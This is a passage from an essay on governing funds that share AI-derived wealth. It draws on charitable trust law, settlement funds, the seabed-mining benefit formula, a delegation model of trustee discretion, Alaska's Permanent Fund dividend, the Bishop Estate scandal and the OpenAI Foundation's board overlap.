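The foundation relied on cy-près (from the French for "as near as possible"), the doctrine that lets courts change the purposes of a charitable trust. If the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable, and the founder had a general wish to do good, a court can move the money to what the judges in *United States v. 263.5 Acres of Land, more or less, Marin County* called "a closely allied purpose". The tests vary by state, and *Appendix 1 Cy Pres Doctrine*, a survey of American law, lists some that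 also let a court act when the purpose has become wasteful.

The foundation could still spend the money in Marin and merely thought it would do more good elsewhere, which weakened its case. The parties settled after almost six months of trial. The San Francisco Foundation handed the trust, by then worth $420 million, to a new Marin body and received more than $6 million for legal fees and transition costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*.

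The judge then heard 21 rival proposals for major projects to benefit "all humankind". The *Los Angeles Times* article "Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund" traces that phrase to Buck's will, but the clause that Augsburger and colleagues quote mentions only Marin.

The trustees of the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania had more success in court. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left his fortune to a school for orphans. The trust now has over $17 billion for roughly 2,100 pupils, and by 2020 it had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent income, according to *America's richest school serves low-income kids* (Fernandez and Keith, 2021). In 1963 a court let the board spend $50 million on a hospital, although the deed reserved the income for the school. In 1970 the court lifted a rule that admitted only "white male orphans". Later changes opened the school to girls and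 to poor children who were not orphans.

In 2020 the court also approved a $350 million plan for six preschools, some of them outside the township where the deed required the school to be. The first opened in September 2023 and serves 150 children, according to Milton Hershey School's *2024 Annual Report* (2024).

The deed was only part of the problem, because it always allowed the board to admit more children as income rose. A judge wrote in 1999 that the Hersheys wanted to help as many children as the income would permit. A narrow purpose gives cautious trustees a respectable excuse for not spending, even when they could get the purpose widened by asking.

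An AI fund that holds shares in one company could easily repeat Buck's experience. Its founder can prepare by listing wider purposes in advance and the asset value that triggers each one. A fund for laid-off workers in California might extend to the whole United States at $1 billion and to other countries at $10 billion. The founder can also copy the "variance power" common among community foundations, which lets a board change a restriction itself. This matters most outside charity law, because the trustees of a non-charitable purpose trust can't count on cy-près to change its purposes.

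### Purposes too loose to bind anyone

In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that had sued them over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement did not require the states to spend any of the money on reducing smoking, though many people expected them to use a good part of it that way. Between 2000 and 2005, according to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the states allocated about 3.5% of the proceeds to tobacco control. About 30% went to health care and 23% to covering state budget shortfalls. Some states sold investors the rights to their future payments for cash up front.

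None of this broke the agreement, because the states had promised nothing about how they would spend the money. The settlement also funded a national foundation to discourage young people from smoking, and that money was much harder to divert because the foundation had a single purpose.

The lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements had the tobacco money in mind. In a $26 billion deal, three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay states and local governments for the companies' part in the addiction crisis. The governments must spend at least 85% of the money on the crisis, and a schedule lists suitable uses, such as treatment and drugs that reverse an overdose. These terms are much stricter than those of the tobacco agreement, though the schedule is long and not exhaustive. A county can also spend the money on a clinic it already runs and use the funds this frees for something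 else, unless state law forbids it.

Nobody can say how well governments have complied overall, because the national deal does not make them publish everything they spend. KFF Health News, an American newsroom, and its research partners tried to trace the more than $6 billion that governments received from opioid settlements in 2022 and 2023. They found that officials had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third for later, but they could not trace the rest because many places had published no reports. An AI fund that earmarks 85% of its money for displaced workers should therefore have to publish every payment and its purpose, so that outsiders can check whether the money reaches those workers.

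### Dividing the money among countries

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to share money from AI with other countries. Companies could distribute part of their profits themselves or through a trust, as under the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, though only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target in 2023. Companies and leading AI states could pay into a multilateral fund that makes grants. A public body could also buy shares along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends to other countries. These dividends would tend to grow as AI caused more economic disruption and people needed the money more.

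The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for a global fund for AI, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). The Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, combining redistribution with technology transfer, training and efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

These proposals leave the hardest choices open. Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should receive equal shares, shares based on population or larger shares if they are poorer, but don't choose. They also point out that if a foreign fund pays individuals directly, outsiders are deciding how to allocate resources within a country, but if it pays the government, politicians may interfere. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that earlier schemes, for genetic resources and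 outer space, rarely reduced imbalances of power. They want agreement on goals and priorities first.

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), a body with more than 170 members, has worked on such a formula for years. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals on the deep seabed beyond national waters are "the common heritage of mankind". The authority must equitably share the financial benefits of mining them, with special regard for developing countries. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the authority, sets out the formula that the authority's Finance Committee has called a useful starting point.

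The formula weighs a country's population against its income per person. In Cooper's figures, a country's payment per inhabitant roughly halves when its average income doubles. Every country receives a small minimum, and none may take more than 16.31% of the total. Some of the results for a notional $250 million a year are:

| Country | Share of population | Income per person | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
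| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | $40.8 million |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | $17.0 million |
| Bangladesh | 2.45% | $1,613 | $11.3 million |
| Nepal | 0.42% | $925 | $3.4 million |
| Germany | 1.26% | $47,639 | $197,981 |
| Singapore | 0.09% | $57,679 | $28,788 |
| Barbados | 0.003% | $16,979 | $28,788 |

Nepal has a third of Germany's population but receives 17 times as much. The cap greatly reduces India's share, which would otherwise be more than a quarter of the money under the formula. India's payment comes to about three cents a person. Actual payments may be smaller still, because in one model that Cooper cites, a single mine would bring in about $90 million to $105 million a year. From that, the authority would first deduct its own costs and compensation for developing countries that mine the same metals on land.

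Direct payments would be cheap to run, but Cooper thinks they would be too small to matter to most countries. His report therefore develops a Common Heritage Fund, which would make grants for deep-sea research and training, at least at first. The formula, adjusted for vulnerability, would cap how much each country could receive, and a country would have to submit a good proposal to get any money. Since poor countries may struggle with the paperwork, the fund would pay up to $15,000 towards an application and aim to decide within 120 days. The grants might well produce useful science, but a farmer in landlocked Nepal would probably notice little benefit.

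Cooper would also bar the fund from paying for anything that mining contractors already have to provide, such as training for scientists from developing countries. AI funds need the same rule, because otherwise a company could use its fund to buy its own products for schools or to pay for retraining it had already promised.

The Common Heritage Fund is still only a concept. Malta's ambassador proposed sharing the seabed's wealth in 1967, but there are still no mining revenues to share. The authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and 46 countries want a pause or a moratorium (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). Jamaica, Brazil and others insisted in July that work on the fund should not rule out other ways of sharing the money (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Greenpeace International (2026) objects that poorer countries would receive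 "mere token payments" while bearing the environmental risks.

A mining company, The Metals Company, may have found a way around the authority. Its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the ISA, but it has applied for American permits covering many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The United States never joined the convention, and other countries dispute whether it can lawfully issue such permits. A worldwide AI fund that depended on a treaty would have the same weakness if a country with a leading AI company stayed out.

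## Deciding how much discretion trustees should have

Each time a fund pays out, somebody has to decide who receives the money, how much, when and in what form. A founder can settle each of these in the charter or leave it to the trustees. The Alaska Permanent Fund, a state fund built from oil revenue, supports an equal annual cash payment to every eligible resident. State law settles who receives the money, when and in what form, and almost all the argument is about how much.

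For a fund that helps workers who lose their jobs to AI, the choices might look like this:

| Decision | Formula | Discretion within limits | Full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives | Everyone who lost a job in an occupation on a published list | People on the list, with up to a tenth of the money for others | Anyone the trustees think AI has harmed |
| How much | 5% of the fund's average value each year | At least 3% and at most 8% | Whatever the trustees think right |
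| When | Every October 1 | Within a year of the job loss | When the trustees are ready |
| In what form | Cash | Cash or training, with at least half in cash | Cash, training, grants to nonprofits or anything else |

A founder can also let trustees divide the money as they like but set a default distribution. For example, if the trustees haven't decided by December 31, the money goes out in equal shares, so they can't withhold it by doing nothing.

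### Arguments for rules and for discretion

The main argument for discretion is that founders can't foresee what people will need. Suppose a charter written in 2026 requires a fund to pay fixed sums to laid-off translators and call-centre staff. If AI's main effect is instead that firms stop hiring graduates, the money will go to the wrong people until the list is changed. Trustees with discretion can also learn from results. They might give cash to half of a first group of workers and retraining to the other half, then move the money to whichever did more good. A fixed formula that funded retraining would require them to keep paying for it even if it didn't work.

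One argument against discretion is that trustees may use it badly. They may gradually come to serve someone other than the beneficiaries, most obviously the founder, for example by buying the founder's products for schools. They may also favour nonprofits run by people they know, or keep putting off decisions because no single delay is clearly wrong. Another argument is that people can't plan around money that depends on someone else's judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that payments from AI profits could serve as a kind of "unemployability insurance", but insurance is of little use to workers who learn whether it will pay only after they lose their jobs.

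These arguments apply unequally to the four decisions. Trustees have the most to learn about the form of payment, so it is a good candidate for discretion. They have the least to learn about timing, and the most temptation to delay, so a founder can usually fix it without losing much. The choice of recipients needs some flexibility but leaves the most room for favouritism, so a list kept by an outside body is attractive.

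### A simple model of how much to pay

How much discretion trustees should have is hard to settle by argument alone, but an economic model helps. In the 1970s Bengt Holmström studied a principal (here, the founder) who hands a decision to an agent (the trustees). The agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay for good decisions and can only rule some choices out.

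Suppose the best payout in any year lies between 2% and 10% of the fund's assets, depending on how great the need is and how well the money can be spent. Call the bottom of that range 0, the top 1, and the best payout x. The founder knows only that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The trustees will know x when they choose the payout, but they like running a large fund, so they always prefer to pay x − b, where b is their bias. If b = 0.2, they want to pay 1.6 percentage points too little. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

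If the charter fixes the payout, the best figure is the average of x, which is ½, or 6% of assets. The expected loss is then the average of (x − ½)² for x between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the trustees have full discretion, they pay x − b. They are wrong by b every year, so the loss is b².

The founder can instead let the trustees pay whatever they like above a floor, f. Whenever x is below f + b, the trustees want to pay less than the floor and have to pay f. Their error is then x − f, and adding up its square from x = 0 to x = f + b gives (f³ + b³)/3. Whenever x is higher, they pay x − b and the loss is b². This happens with probability 1 − f − b. Altogether:

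expected loss = (f³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − f − b)

As f rises, the loss changes at the rate f² − b², so it falls until f reaches b and rises afterwards. The best floor is therefore b. Putting f = b into the formula gives a loss of 2b³/3 + b² − 2b³, which simplifies to b² − 4b³/3. This floor makes intuitive sense because the trustees then pay the minimum whenever x lies between 0 and 2b, and b is the average of those values.

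| Bias (b) | Loss with a fixed payout | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best floor | Best floor, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 4.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 6.0% |

Taking square roots converts the losses into typical errors. At b = 0.2, a fixed payout misses by about 2.3 percentage points of assets, full discretion by 1.6 and discretion above a floor by 1.4. So mildly biased trustees are much better than a rigid formula, and the floor adds a modest improvement. Once b passes about 0.29, full discretion becomes worse than a fixed payout, and discretion is better only with a floor. At b = 0.5, the floor is so high that the trustees never want to pay more than the minimum, so they have no discretion in practice.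 The floor also makes the trustees overpay in some years, one in five at b = 0.2.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving that in this simple case the principal does best by allowing one unbroken range of choices. In their own version the agent wants to do too much, so the range has a cap; it would have a floor if the agent wanted to do too little. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the analysis to more general cases and found that an unbroken range is still best when the principal and agent want sufficiently similar things.

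### What the model omits

The trustees in the model know the best payout without having to work for it. Real trustees have to commission research and visit projects, and they have little reason to do so if the charter leaves them nothing to decide. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to make an effort to learn the facts. They find that forbidding the choices close to the one the agent would make in ignorance can help, because it makes staying ignorant less attractive. A charter that banned payouts of around 4% or 5% for this reason would look very odd. But trustees' incentive to learn matters for AI funds, which will need a good deal of research to spend well. A tight rule limits the effect of trustees' bias, but it may also leave them less informed.

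Founders also don't know how biased trustees will be, though in theory this is less serious than it seems. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that if large errors are bad enough compared with small ones, the principal should set the same limit for every agent rather than try to sort them by bias.

Founders also don't know how likely each payout is to be the best one. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Reversed to fit trustees who underpay, the rule sets a high default payout and lets trustees depart from it only by making a substantial cut. This prevents the small cuts they would always like to make. Many organisations already work in a similar way, with a standard course of action and a hurdle for exceptions. However, the exact rule sets the limits of trustees' discretion by lottery, and without the lottery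 no hurdle improves the worst case. Even with the lottery, the worst-case loss at b = 0.2 falls only from 0.040 to 0.039. The gain is large only for very biased trustees (from 0.25 to 0.17 at b = 0.5). The result therefore gives only weak support to ordinary default rules.

Kleiner notes in *Optimal delegation* that most of this literature treats a single decision along one dimension. Trustees decide four things at once, and a floor on the total doesn't stop them from paying their friends. The model also assumes that the founder can enforce the floor, and Alaska's experience suggests that this is the most worrying assumption.

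### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's revenue from mineral leases and royalties into a permanent fund. The constitution allows the state only to invest the principal, but it lets the legislature decide how to use the income. Lawmakers first planned a dividend that rose with each person's years of residence. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan as unequal treatment, and in 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000.

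The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula that followed. The corporation that manages the fund added up the fund's net income over the past five years and took 21% of the total. Half of that went into a dividend account, and the Department of Revenue divided it by the number of eligible residents. For example, if the fund earned $15 billion over five years, 21% would be $3.15 billion and half of that $1.575 billion, so 630,000 recipients would get $2,500 each. Because 21% of five years' income is roughly one average year's income, Alaskans got about half of what the fund earned in a typical year, and the averaging softened the effect of a bad year.

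The formula lasted for more than three decades, until the oil price crashed and the state's revenue fell. In 2016 the legislature appropriated about $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million. Each person received $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called it the hardest decision of his time as governor, but said it was necessary if there were to be future dividends.

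Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the constitution let the legislature dedicate the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto. They relied on a sentence that sends the income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and said the dividend formula was such a law.

The court ruled against them unanimously. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue in advance, because its framers wanted elected officials to reconsider all spending each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the judges found no sign that lawmakers or voters had meant to exempt payments from it. The dividend therefore needed a yearly appropriation like any other spending, and the governor could veto it. The legislature had appropriated the money every year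 since 1982, apparently in case a court ruled this way.

The evidence in the case reflects the old argument between rules and discretion. A 1976 legislative report said the disputed sentence would give future legislatures "maximum flexibility" with the fund's earnings. Supporters had cited that flexibility to answer critics who feared that a locked-up fund would be useless in an emergency. Forty years later, Walker used it to cut the dividend.

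In 2018 lawmakers adopted a second formula, which limited the total the state could take from the fund to 5.25% of its average market value over five years, according to Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018). The rate has since dropped to 5%. This money pays for both dividends and public services, and in effect the law no longer determines how lawmakers divide it. The old dividend formula is still law, but the state has not followed it since 2015, as KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026) reports.

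The two sums have changed in very different ways. The draw figures below come from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, and the dividend figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year of dividend | Total draw for that budget year | Payment per person, with any energy relief |
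|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.93 billion | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $3.09 billion | $992 |
| 2021 | $3.07 billion | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3.36 billion | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $3.53 billion | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $3.66 billion | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $4.0 billion | $1,200 |

The draw rises slowly and predictably, while the dividend tripled in 2022 and fell by more than half the next year. The 2025 payment was the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026).

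This year's dividend illustrates the uncertainty. In January Governor Mike Dunleavy was proposing about $3,600 a person. A House committee raised that to about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. The full House then cut it to about $1,500 (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). Senate leaders held out for $1,000. In October most Alaskans received $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, estimates in *The Friday column* that the old formula would have paid about $3,900.

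Alaska's legislators have serious reasons for paying smaller dividends. "We have schools that are falling apart, literally falling apart," Bert Stedman, who co-chairs the Senate Finance Committee, said in KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's general-purpose revenue, and without it Alaskans would probably have to pay an income or sales tax. But economists point out that cutting an equal payment works like a regressive tax. A $2,000 cut to each dividend hardly matters to a surgeon in Anchorage, but it takes $10,000 from a family of five in a village with no road.

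Whether or not the cuts were wise, the people who decide on the dividend also need the money for their other plans. In the model, this means they have a large b. The dividend formula was supposed to restrain them, but they could override it with an ordinary budget vote or a veto.

The formula for the draw is also only an ordinary law, and a simple majority could vote to take more. Yet lawmakers have kept to it, and the draw for the 2026 budget year was exactly 5% of the five-year average. I suspect lawmakers' own interests explain the difference.

 

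Legislators care about a limit on total withdrawals because it protects next year's budget, whereas the dividend competes with every programme they would like to fund. Norway's spending rule has likewise lasted since 2001 without being law. Politicians can keep a rule that isn't legally binding, but they are much less likely to when breaking it would pay for something they want.

The rules may soon change again. Stone's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026) reports that Walker, who ran for governor again this year, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 each. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, said during the campaign that it was "magical thinking" to promise $4,000 dividends with no new taxes, according to KYUK's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins pitches himself as a changemaker in Alaska governor's race* (2026). Inquisitr's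 *Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Alaska Democrat elected governor since 1998, AP projects* reports that he expects to propose a "moderate" dividend and a constitutional amendment that would tighten the limit on withdrawals. Keithley objects in *The fiscal amendment* (2026) that such an amendment would protect the government's income and leave families with no guarantee, and he wants the dividend in the constitution too.

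In a milder example, North Dakota's governor wants lawmakers to raise the transfer from the state's oil-funded Legacy Fund from 8% to 9% of the fund's value in each two-year budget, partly to pay for property tax relief, according to *Governor Armstrong's 2027-29 Budget Proposal*.

A founder who wants a formula to last therefore has to keep the people it restrains from changing it easily. For a public AI fund, that means a constitution or a law that needs more than a simple majority to change, and an automatic appropriation. A formula in a company-owned LLC's agreement is even weaker than an Alaskan statute unless independent managers can veto changes to it. But an entrenched formula also binds the government in a crisis. If Alaska's formula had been in the constitution in 2016, Walker would have had to find nearly $700 million elsewhere during an oil crash.

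### How courts review trustees' decisions

Where the charter leaves a choice to the trustees, a court offers only limited protection against a bad decision. The basic tests are the same as for Ruth, the grandmother's neighbour. Trustees must act honestly, give the decision real thought and stay within the charter. Judges also generally intervene if trustees favour themselves or use a power for a purpose it wasn't meant for, and they may intervene if a decision is so unreasonable that no sensible trustee could have made it.

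Two English cases suggest when a court will intervene. In *Klug v Klug* (1918), a mother who was one of two trustees refused to help her daughter because the daughter had married without her consent. The judge ordered the payment because the mother had not considered whether her daughter needed the money. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees had for years signed whatever the founder put in front of them, without realising that they had any choice. The court set most of those decisions aside. The managers of a company's benefit fund could easily start doing the same, though a court would need evidence of it and a complaint from someone entitled to make one.

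Trustees' decisions are often hard to challenge for lack of evidence. In *Re Beloved Wilkes's Charity* (1851), trustees had to choose a boy to train for the ministry, preferring candidates from certain parishes if they found a suitable one. They picked a boy from elsewhere whose brother, a clergyman, had recommended him, and gave no reasons. The court let the choice stand because nobody could show bad faith. Judges can examine the reasons that trustees give, but at common law trustees usually don't have to give any. A charter that requires written reasons therefore makes the trustees' discretion much easier to review, even if it doesn't narrow it.

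Founders often grant trustees "absolute" or "uncontrolled" discretion, but courts can still review their decisions. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, trustees with "absolute" discretion must still act in good faith and follow the terms and purposes of the trust. American courts normally ask whether a decision was within the bounds of reasonable judgment. "Absolute" discretion largely removes that test, so courts mainly check whether trustees acted honestly and for a proper purpose. English courts also insist on a minimum of honesty and good faith that no wording can exclude.

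That minimum does little for people if the fund's purpose is as loose as benefiting "humanity". A founder who wants courts to be useful should avoid calling the trustees' discretion "absolute", list the things trustees must consider and require them to record how they did so. But every item on a long list gives an unhappy applicant something to sue over, and trustees may spend more effort on the paperwork than on the decision.

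Company law can be even looser. Courts usually defer to directors of nonprofit corporations much as they do to business directors, provided the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest. In Delaware, an LLC's agreement can completely remove the managers' duties of loyalty and care. It can't remove the implied duty to deal fairly under the contract, but that duty mostly protects the parties to the contract, which don't include the public.

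Courts may refuse to consider the merits when a fund is governed by statute. In the dividend case, Alaska's judges said they could not base their decision on the merits of the programme. They decided who had the power to set the dividend and left the amount to the politicians.

### Limits that change with experience

A charter can start with tight limits on the trustees' discretion and loosen them as the trustees build up a record, so the founder doesn't have to choose the right amount at the start. For example, the trustees might at first decide how to spend a tenth of each year's money, while a formula allocates the rest. After five years, an outside evaluator could compare what the two parts achieved, and the trustees' share could rise to a third if their part had done better. If they missed two payment deadlines, their share could automatically fall back to a tenth.

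Limits on trustees' discretion can tighten automatically, because trustees who are performing badly should not make that decision. Loosening the limits should require the consent of someone outside the fund, since good results over a few years may be luck, and trustees will choose safe projects if they know an evaluation is coming.

The delegation model suggests that, with b = 0.2 and the floor set to match, trustees should pay the minimum in about two years out of five. If they pay it nine years out of ten, either they are much more reluctant to spend than the founder thought or the floor is too high for the opportunities they have. Nobody can tell which from the payout figures alone, so the charter should require an outside review when this happens rather than an automatic change.

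Limits can also change on a timetable, as Alaska's did when the permitted draw went from 5.25% to 5%. A timetable is simple and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't adjust to what people learn along the way. An AI fund might make better use of one by having the trustees' wider powers expire after ten years unless an outside enforcer renews them. The trustees would then have to justify keeping their discretion, and if nobody acted, the fund would go back to paying by formula.

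Some founders will prefer to keep the final say and promise not to use it. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a principal who deals with one agent after another over a long period. They find that when the agents' bias is small, the best arrangement is almost always to let agents decide up to a threshold. The principal's patience matters because a principal who overrules agents whenever it suits her will soon lose their trust. A company that owns its own benefit fund is in a similar position. Its promise is most reliable while it expects to need a good reputation for many years, and least reliable in a crisis, when it may badly want the money back.

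## Choosing, paying and removing trustees

Even a charter that carefully limits trustees' discretion leaves them some decisions that outsiders can't easily check, so the founder also has to decide who the trustees are, what they earn and how they can lose the job. The grandmother could pick Ruth because she had known her for years. But a fund that may last for decades needs a way to keep finding good trustees after the founder has died or gone out of business.

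### Who appoints the trustees

Founders usually appoint the first trustees themselves, which is reasonable because founders know what they want and can persuade well-known people to serve. It is harder to decide who should pick the successors.

| Who appoints | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Cares about the purpose and can recruit widely | Trustees may protect the founder who gave them the job |
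| The sitting trustees | Keeps out both politicians and the company | They may choose their friends, and nobody corrects them |
| A government | Voters can punish bad choices | Seats become rewards for allies |
| A court | Judges normally have no stake in the fund | Judges may later have to rule on people they chose |
| The beneficiaries, by vote | The people with most to lose have the power | Few may vote, and a worldwide fund has no electoral roll |
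| Named outside bodies, such as a university or a union | No single interest controls the board | Trustees may act as delegates for whoever sent them |

A founder can mix these methods. On a board of five, the company, a workers' organisation and a court might each appoint one trustee, and the sitting trustees the other two, so that no outside appointer has a majority. Court appointment led to one of the worst scandals in American charity, in Hawaii, although it looks the most neutral of the six methods.

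### The Bishop Estate

Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess, died in 1884 and left about 375,000 acres, roughly 9% of the islands, to support what became the Kamehameha Schools. Under her will, there were to be five trustees, a majority of whom could act for all, and the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court were to fill vacancies, choosing only Protestants. By the mid-1990s the trust was worth as much as $10 billion by some estimates, and its schools taught about 3,000 pupils.

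State law allowed the trustees a percentage of the trust's receipts, which came to about $800,000 to $1 million a year for each trustee. These were some of the best-paid jobs in Hawaii, and the justices gave them to members of the small political circle that many of the state's judges also owed their careers to. In 1997 the trustees included a former speaker of the state House, a former president of the state Senate and a lawyer who had served on the commission that nominates judges.

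The trust had no chief executive, and each trustee ran part of it. The trustee in charge of education interfered so much in the schools that parents, pupils and alumni marched in protest in May 1997. In August five respected residents, including a federal judge and a law professor, published a newspaper essay called "Broken Trust". Within days the governor asked the attorney general to investigate.

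The inquiries found that trustees had invested their own money alongside the trust's in a methane gas venture, on which the trust lost tens of millions of dollars. This is a form of self-dealing, because a trustee with a personal stake in a failing business has a reason to keep putting trust money into it. A reviewer working for the probate court also found that the trustees had held back about $350 million of income instead of spending it on the schools.

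Removing the trustees took 21 months from the essay's publication. Two trustees sued to remove the one who ran the schools, and the Internal Revenue Service threatened to end the trust's tax exemption unless all five left. In May 1999 a judge removed her. The next day another judge suspended three of the other trustees and accepted the resignation of the fifth. All five had left permanently by the end of the year.

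The reforms dealt with most of what had gone wrong. Four of the five justices had already announced in December 1997 that they would stop choosing trustees, and the probate court took over. Its screening committee publishes the names of finalists and invites comments on them. Trustees now serve at most two five-year terms and leave daily management to a chief executive. After the legislature replaced percentage-based pay with a rule of "reasonable" compensation, trustees' pay fell to roughly a tenth of what their predecessors had taken.

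A court still appoints the trustees, so court appointment was probably not the main fault. The old system had secret selection, enormous pay and no fixed terms, and the new one changed all three. An AI fund that gave its trustees rewards like the old ones would attract the same kind of competition for seats, whoever appointed them.

### What trustees need to know

A qualification that makes sense to a founder can later serve no purpose, as happened with Bishop's rule about Protestants. A charter will stay useful for longer if it lists the skills the board needs as a whole. For a fund that pays displaced workers, these might be experience in running large cash programmes and managing investments, and knowledge of labour economics and trust law. At least one trustee should probably have lived on the sort of payment the fund makes, since a board of executives may not understand why a claimant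 without a bank account never gets her money.

OpenAI tried to hear from such people without giving them seats. In 2025 it convened a temporary commission that included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and held forums across California. The commission gave non-binding advice and disbanded after making its report, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation later acted on one recommendation, a $50 million community fund. The commission also wanted a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business, but could not require it.

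### Independence from the company

In October 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls, according to OpenAI Report Card, a website run by critics. The foundation's own announcements are consistent with that count. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July.

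The overlap would have been slightly larger without the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Delaware's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan under pressure from the two offices. They then agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to a new plan.

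The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of these conditions. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Anyone who sits on both boards must take yearly training in the duties owed to each. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

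Some of these conditions are weaker than they look. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent, and the company's chief compliance officer helps give the training on divided loyalty. Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that the power to remove directors is "non-exclusive", so the foundation may not be the only body that can dismiss them. But the condition with a deadline worked, and the foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks early.

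OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that sharing directors helps its mission and commercial success "advance together" and helps "avoid fragmented governance". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, adds that the foundation's stake is worth more when the company does well, so there is more to give away. Both points have some merit. Directors who know the business can oversee it better than strangers can, and a hostile foundation could badly damage the company and therefore the foundation's own assets.

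Having duties to both the foundation and the company becomes a problem when their interests conflict, as with Sam Altman's proposed 5% equity gift to a US fund. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and AI safety advocates, notes that OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the foundation's. Issuing new shares would dilute every investor's stake. If the shares came from the foundation, it would bear the whole cost, and nine of the eleven people deciding on its behalf would also have duties to the company.

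If those nine stepped aside, the remaining two would normally be too few for a valid vote of the full board. The foundation could solve this by giving a committee of Kolter and Christiano its own lawyers and financial advisers and the final say on any deal with the company. The conditions don't require such a committee. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though the foundation has hired people to make grants.

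California tried the opposite arrangement in the 1990s. When nonprofit health insurers became businesses, the state had them put their charitable assets into new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI and its foundation are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". A separate board is better placed to sell shares or refuse a bad deal, but separation means giving up control of the business, which many of OpenAI's critics want the foundation to keep.

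The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about three-quarters of the votes, and it pays for research and health programmes from the proceeds. In November 2025, seven of the company's directors left after a dispute over how quickly to renew its board, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair too. Critics of OpenAI cite the foundation's "fully independent board", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy described it in January 2026, but that description was already too strong because the foundation and the company shared a chair.

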